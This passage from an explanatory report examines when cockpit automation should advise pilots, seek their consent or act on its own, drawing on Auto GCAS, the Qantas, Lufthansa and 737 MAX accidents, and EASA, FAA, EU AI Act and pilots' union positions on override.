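On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable speeds, the flight computers switched to a mode without the hard limit that keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. French investigators found that one pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and that the crew did not respond to a stall warning that sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died. The hard limit would have prevented the stall in normal operation, but it also depends on sensors.

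### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that such crashes account for 26 percent of F-16 losses but 75 percent of pilot deaths. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft to prevent them. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to project the aircraft's path, and starts a recovery at the last instant.

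The recovery starts without the pilot's agreement, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. Disagreement is unlikely because the system acts so late that a pilot who is alert and can see the ground will normally have pulled up already. The system also does not act if it can't verify its data, such as which way up the aircraft is. The FAA VAIL Project, which describes these design priorities, adds that pilots turn off automation that constantly interferes with their flying. A few unnecessary pull-ups could therefore do more harm than the discomfort they cause, because pilots might turn the system off and lose its protection.

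*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a pilot who could not have consented to a recovery. Under the break-even rule, the default matters a great deal in such a case. If the system had to wait for consent, an unconscious pilot would in effect decline every recovery, right or wrong (a = 1, b = 1). A system that acts unless the pilot objects avoids this, because the pilot declines nothing (a = 0, b = 0) and the override does no harm.

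Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The counts may differ because the two organisations last updated them at different times. Both have an interest in the system's success, and a count of saves leaves out any unnecessary activations. Even so, a dozen rescues are strong evidence that the system works in the situation it was built for.

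### Automation that acted on false data

Three sets of accidents and incidents show the danger of a veto that is missing, slow or hard to use. In all of them, the automation acted on false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when the nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had sent false spikes in angle-of-attack data, and the flight computers had reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, many of them by throwing them against the ceiling. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes later.

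The Qantas crew had no chance to decline the first dive, and they could not override it quickly enough to prevent the injuries. A consent prompt would have been useless in a genuine stall, which also leaves pilots only seconds to act. The bureau knew of no other dive with this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Because the error was so rare, removing the hard limit could have caused more accidents than it prevented. Airbus instead changed the software to reject such data spikes.

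The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 had more time. On 5 November 2014, their Airbus A321 was climbing through about 31,000 feet after leaving Bilbao when it began to descend by itself. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at similar readings, so the computers used those two and rejected the third, which was correct. According to German investigators, the aircraft descended at up to about 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off.

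The pilots stopped the descent by holding the sidestick back, but the computers kept commanding the nose down. To stop these commands, the crew had to switch off air data units, which they did after consulting technicians on the ground. This put the computers into a mode without the hard stall limit. A veto of this kind works only if the crew have enough altitude to find it and know how to use it. The following month, the European regulator issued an emergency directive with a procedure for the fault.

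The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack was high. It relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 after take-off from Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again 5 seconds after he released the switch. Pulling back on the control column, which stops other automatic movements of the tail on a 737, did not stop MCAS.

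Two cut-off switches between the seats would have stopped MCAS completely. But the manuals did not mention MCAS, and the crew did not identify the problem. All 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, used the cut-off switches and landed safely.

Boeing had told pilots about the switches that cut electric power to the tail's trim motor before MCAS activated wrongly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Ethiopian investigators' data show that the crew used them about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the tail. By then the aircraft was badly out of balance and gaining speed, and the pilots could not turn the heavy wheel that moves the tail by hand. The data indicate that they restored the electric power, after which MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died.

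Both crews had a way to stop MCAS, and the second crew used it, so an override does not guarantee safety. In the break-even rule, declining wrong advice does no harm, but for these crews each second of delay made recovery harder. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about 4 seconds. The two crews had to respond while the same faulty sensor was setting off several other alarms.

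### The King Air crew who left Autoland on

The operator of the King Air that landed itself in Colorado says both pilots stayed capable throughout and chose to leave Autoland on (Aviation A2Z, 2025). Garmin designed the system to take full control if someone activates it, or automatically if the pilot stops responding (AOPA, *King Air autolands in Colorado*, 2025).

Officials have confirmed only part of the operator's account. In a statement quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed the activation, the safe landing and a loss of communication with air traffic control. It did not say whether the pilots could have taken over. Garmin also confirmed the activation and promised more details later, according to Thurber (2025). The claim that the crew chose to leave the system on therefore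 rests on the operator's word.

If the operator is right, the crew got most of the benefit of a veto without using it, because they could watch the approach and take over if it went wrong. The automation did not need their consent, so it would also have landed the aircraft if the loss of cabin pressure had left them unconscious. But one good landing is weak evidence of how often Autoland would choose badly, or whether a crew would notice in time.

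### When to advise, ask or act

The cases point to four conditions that help decide whether automation should advise, wait for consent or act by itself.

| Condition | Advice | Consent | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes, enough to compare options | Enough to read and check one proposal | Seconds, or no pilot able to respond |
| Reliability | The system often lacks relevant facts | Usually right, with errors that pilots can see | Very high, with checks on its own data |
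| What only the pilot knows | A lot | Something that could change the answer | Little or nothing |
| Reversibility | The choice is hard to undo | The action is costly to undo once it starts | Pilots can stop or reverse it quickly |

The first consideration is how much time the pilot has, because a pilot can't use knowledge that takes too long to apply. TCAS falls between advice and automatic action. Its instructions leave a pilot time to act but hardly any to deliberate, so airlines decide in advance that crews should follow them and train crews to do so. Requiring the pilot's consent is a poor compromise in such cases, because pilots are most likely to approve a faulty proposal under time pressure.

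Reliability depends on how a system handles bad data as well as how rarely it fails. Auto GCAS inhibits itself when its data are unreliable, whereas MCAS kept acting on one bad sensor. Pilots must also be able to turn an automatic system off while they can still recover the aircraft. The Lufthansa crew had thousands of feet in which to work out how to do this, but the two 737 MAX crews were close to the ground.

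The conditions can conflict. The Qantas dive was over in seconds, which favours automatic action, but the injuries could not be reversed. The remedy was better sensor checks, because no pilot could have vetoed the dive in time.

When a crew must choose an airport after an engine failure, advice they can decline is usually the better option. They usually have several minutes to decide, and they may know about a sick passenger or a queue of aircraft that the program hasn't taken into account. The second airport on the list is often nearly as good as the first, so a mistaken refusal may do little harm. If there is a fire on board and only one runway within reach, refusing could kill everyone, and the crew are better off following a rule they learned before the flight, which is to land there unless they can see that the runway is unusable.

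## What regulators, pilots' unions and manufacturers say about the last word

European regulators and pilots' unions agree that pilots should have the last word over artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would let some systems act without waiting for approval, as long as the pilot can override them, while the unions want the pilot to approve every action first. Both base their positions on safety and accountability and say very little about stress.

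### EASA's levels of AI

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorted AI systems by how much authority people give them. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems are "advanced automation". In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for software that processes information in the background.

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | How a person can refuse |
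|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the pilot | The AI has no part in the decision | There is nothing to refuse |
| 1A | Adds to what the pilot can see or notice | The pilot | Ignores it |
| 1B | Helps the pilot choose a decision or action | The pilot | Declines the advice |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | The pilot, or the AI under the pilot's direction | Overrides it at any time |
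| 2B | Shares a goal with the pilot and can renegotiate who does what | The pilot, or the AI under the pilot's direction | Overrides it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | The AI | A supervisor, perhaps on the ground, overrides it when needed |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | The AI | Nobody can during the flight |

Under EASA's classification, an AI program that recommends an airport is Level 1B. At Level 2, the pilot remains accountable for the flight even when the AI has made a decision. EASA has said that accountability at Level 3 will need separate thought.

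Level 2 includes both management by consent and management by exception, so the label doesn't show what happens when a busy pilot fails to respond. EASA's example leaves this open. An AI system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the extra drag affects how the aircraft flies, but EASA would allow designs that don't require the crew to acknowledge the message.

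The levels also apply only to AI, which in the 2024 paper means software that learns from data. The experimental tablet that steered pilots towards Hanover used a weighted formula, not machine learning. This guidance would therefore probably not cover it, although using a formula did not make its recommendations any easier to resist.

### What the November 2025 proposal would require

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, under rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety. They cover AI at Levels 1 and 2. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, adds that they exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. An AI that advises pilots on airports is therefore more likely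 to be approved than one that flies the aircraft.

According to 120magl, the clause on human-centred design would require a system to explain its output to its users, help them share an understanding of the situation with it, allow tasks to be reassigned, and help manage errors. Override comes up only in an example, in which an air traffic controller rejects the AI's solution to a conflict between aircraft. But EASA's 2024 definition of Level 2 includes the ability to override the system at any time. If the final rules keep that definition, a system that pilots cannot override would not qualify as Level 2.

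According to the 2024 concept paper, a company seeking approval should design explanations that let the pilot judge whether the AI's decision is appropriate. They might include the AI's goal, the circumstances it considered, the source of its data, and any trade-off it made between risk and cost. A captain with a sick passenger could then see that the program recommended an airport partly because it was cheaper for the airline, and disregard that reason.

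Two of EASA's suggestions could make bad advice harder to refuse. The agency sees no need for real-time explanations in time-critical situations, and would rely on pilots' training on the system instead. This makes sense for a collision warning, but a crew with five minutes to choose an airport might still have time for one useful reason. EASA also notes that pilots who trust a system may accept less detail. In the NASA experiment by Sadler and colleagues, pilots who saw a reassuring percentage checked the underlying data less, so pilots who already trust the system may most need a reason to recheck the data.

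None of this binds manufacturers yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

### What the June 2026 concept paper added

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a new draft of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from stored knowledge). EASA (2026) acknowledges in its announcement that some of these systems would operate with the human user on the ground or with no user present.

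EASA proposes two substitutes for the pilot's supervision, according to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, while under delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors the first. Remote oversight has the weakness that Dekker and Woods found in air traffic control, where alarms tend to come too early or too late. Delegated oversight gives the last word to a second machine, and its value depends on whether that machine would fail in the same circumstances as the first.

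The draft also introduces a "net safety benefit". Regulators have traditionally assessed what happens if a system fails, without crediting it for the accidents it prevents. EASA would let a system that clearly makes flying safer meet a standard of assurance one level lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. Like the break-even rule for refusals, this could favour automation that acts without consent, such as a system that rescues unconscious pilots.

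### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and interrupt it. They must also be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the terms used for cockpit aids, this covers both declining and overriding.

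Article 14 of the AI Act affects aircraft manufacturers only indirectly, through EU aviation rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. EASA's November 2025 proposal is the first step towards such rules.

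The phrase "take into account" also leaves room for judgement. EASA could conclude that a pilot should be able to override a route change at any time, but that a three-second emergency manoeuvre needs a different safeguard. An airport adviser on a tablet might not count as a safety component at all.

### The American position

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent of EASA's levels. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes introducing AI gradually, within the existing safety system, and distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that continues to learn in service. It treats AI as a tool and warns against describing it as a person, partly to keep human responsibility clear. EASA talks of human-AI "teaming" but shares some of this caution, using "situation representation" for AI systems because "situation awareness"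 would make the software sound human.

The FAA's binding rules on override predate its interest in AI. Its design standards for large airliners require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Each pilot must have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot, and pushing the flight controls against it must not create a hazard. A test pilot can check both autopilot requirements by pressing the disconnect button and pushing the controls.

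Testing whether a pilot can refuse a persuasive recommendation is harder than testing an aid's controls. An aid that recommends airports could pass every one of those control tests and still mislead most crews about Hanover.

### What the pilots' unions want

In their 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) say that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The pilot should see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in each, then choose one, "if any", and start any action. They also say that pilots must be able to override any automation that acts on an AI system's output.

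The unions' position amounts to management by consent for every AI system, meaning that the system acts only after the pilot agrees, plus a right to override it afterwards. EASA's Level 2 would let an AI choose and carry out an action by itself under the pilot's oversight. The two positions differ most when the pilot is too busy to respond, because a system following the unions' position would wait and a Level 2 system might not. It isn't clear whether the unions would accept a program that recommends a single airport, since that is arguably either one option or a fixed outcome.

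The unions' main argument concerns liability. If a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is responsible, and people may then choose whatever protects them from blame. Suppose a captain thinks a landing has a 2 percent chance of going wrong at the recommended airport and a 1.5 percent chance at another. If the captain expects twice as much blame for a mishap after refusing advice, the expected blame is 2 × 1.5 = 3 units for refusing and 2 units for obeying, so a captain who wants to avoid blame would choose the more dangerous airport.

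The unions want AI to have no more authority or liability than any normal aircraft system, and pilots to have as much control as they have responsibility. This would settle who decides but not remove the captain's fear of blame, since a pilot with full authority is also fully responsible for rejecting the AI's advice. Treating AI like any normal aircraft system would also allow it more authority than limiting it to "only options", because pilots must already obey collision-avoidance orders and cannot override the hard limits on an Airbus in normal operation.

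ECA and IFALPA also reject "black box" systems on board, meaning systems whose reasoning nobody can trace. EASA wants this reasoning to be traceable as far as practicable but accepts that this may not always be possible. Designers would then have to limit the remaining risk by other means. Avoiding black boxes can reduce accuracy somewhat, as Quintero Guzman and colleagues found with airport rankings.

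Pilots' unions have an interest in keeping pilots in charge and employed. In their paper, they also ask for collective payment for the flight data used to train AI systems. But they want pilots to have "calibrated trust", which means relying on a system as much as its actual performance justifies, rather than always trusting themselves over it. They object to campaigns that promote trust in AI as a kind of branding.

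### Manufacturers' promises and what would test them

Developers of cockpit AI make similar promises. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Ryan quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." The company intends the software to let the crew trace its reasoning. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) lists help for pilots as one of the first intended uses.

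In 1996, an FAA human-factors team recorded the large manufacturers' design principles. Boeing's first principle was that the pilot is the final authority for the operation of the airplane. One of Airbus's was that automation should not work against the pilot's inputs within the normal flight envelope, except when absolutely necessary for safety. Boeing had the same principle two decades later, when it put MCAS on the 737 MAX, but the principle did not protect crews from a mistaken assumption about how quickly they would respond.

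A design requirement must specify a situation, a measure and a pass mark. For an aid that recommends airports, a regulator could plant a serious flaw in the top recommendation and require at least 90 percent of crews to notice it and choose a safe alternative. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 29 successful crews in a row, because if the true success rate were 90 percent, such a run would occur only 4.7 percent of the time (0.9²⁹). A test that allowed a few failures would need more than 29 crews, whereas NASA tested its Emergency Landing Planner with five.

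EASA's explanation objectives name the right outcome, that pilots can judge whether the AI's decision is appropriate, but set no threshold for meeting it. Existing standards don't set one either. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* describes current certification specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for this purpose.

### When there is no second pilot

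Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots would make it harder for pilots to exercise their final say. The more modest version, called extended minimum-crew operations, would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board. Supporters expect savings on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that crews can take turns sleeping. Critics worry that a lone pilot could fall ill or fall asleep, and that a resting colleague would need time to wake up and understand an emergency.

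Another pilot can also question the machine's advice. Suppose each pilot has a 40 percent chance of missing a flaw in a recommendation. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time. But, as Olson noted, both pilots tend to understand the automation in similar ways. With a correlation r between their mistakes, the chance that both miss the flaw is:

0.4² + r × 0.4 × 0.6

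If r is 0.5, two pilots together miss 28 percent of flaws. Removing the second pilot would raise that to 40 percent, a smaller increase than if the pilots were fully independent, but still a large one.

EASA gives a "virtual co-pilot" for single-pilot operations as its example of Level 2B. Such a system should be able to evaluate the pilot's own solution and argue for another, which could catch a captain's mistakes. But it is poorly suited to assess whether the captain should refuse its own recommendation, because its objection would come from the same data and reasoning as the advice. The captain would have to overrule it with no one else in the cockpit to consult, and would bear the responsibility alone. A pilot on the ground could provide an independent opinion if the radio link works and that pilot is not busy with another aircraft.

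A study published by EASA in 2025 examined extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise. It found too little evidence that, with current cockpit designs, these operations could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The concerns included fatigue, incapacitation and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. Because the cruise is usually the quietest part of the flight, the case for a single pilot throughout is weaker still. The FAA requires at least two pilots on scheduled airliners.

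The European DARWIN project's favourable assessment of its own digital co-pilot does not overturn EASA's conclusion, because reducing one pilot's workload does not address what happens when that pilot is asleep, or when the digital co-pilot is wrong and nobody else is there to notice.

### Is stress a reason for the right to refuse?

EASA comes closest to treating stress as a design concern when it discusses the timing of explanations. It wants systems to inform pilots before acting, partly to avoid startling them. It also warns that long explanations take mental effort to absorb. These points are about how an AI system should communicate and don't give a reason for letting pilots refuse.

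Under American certification rules, workload is a factor in setting the minimum number of crew, and it includes the mental effort of diagnosing and coping with emergencies. Article 14 of the AI Act aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Severe stress could arguably count as a health risk to the pilot, but the article does not mention the stress of the person overseeing the system.

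The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA mention stress only as something to train for. They urge great caution with sensors that monitor pilots' heart rate, gaze or brain activity, and want firm limits to stop employers from using the data for surveillance or punishment. Researchers need such measurements to find out whether a veto reduces stress, but the measurement itself could add to the stress of pilots who fear how an airline might use the readings.

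The right to refuse is based on safety and accountability, so it would still be justified if it were found to do nothing for stress. The disadvantage is that manufacturers don't have to show that pilots feel able to use it. The FOCUS prototype might have met a rule that required only that pilots could cancel the support, even though its tablet was neglected.
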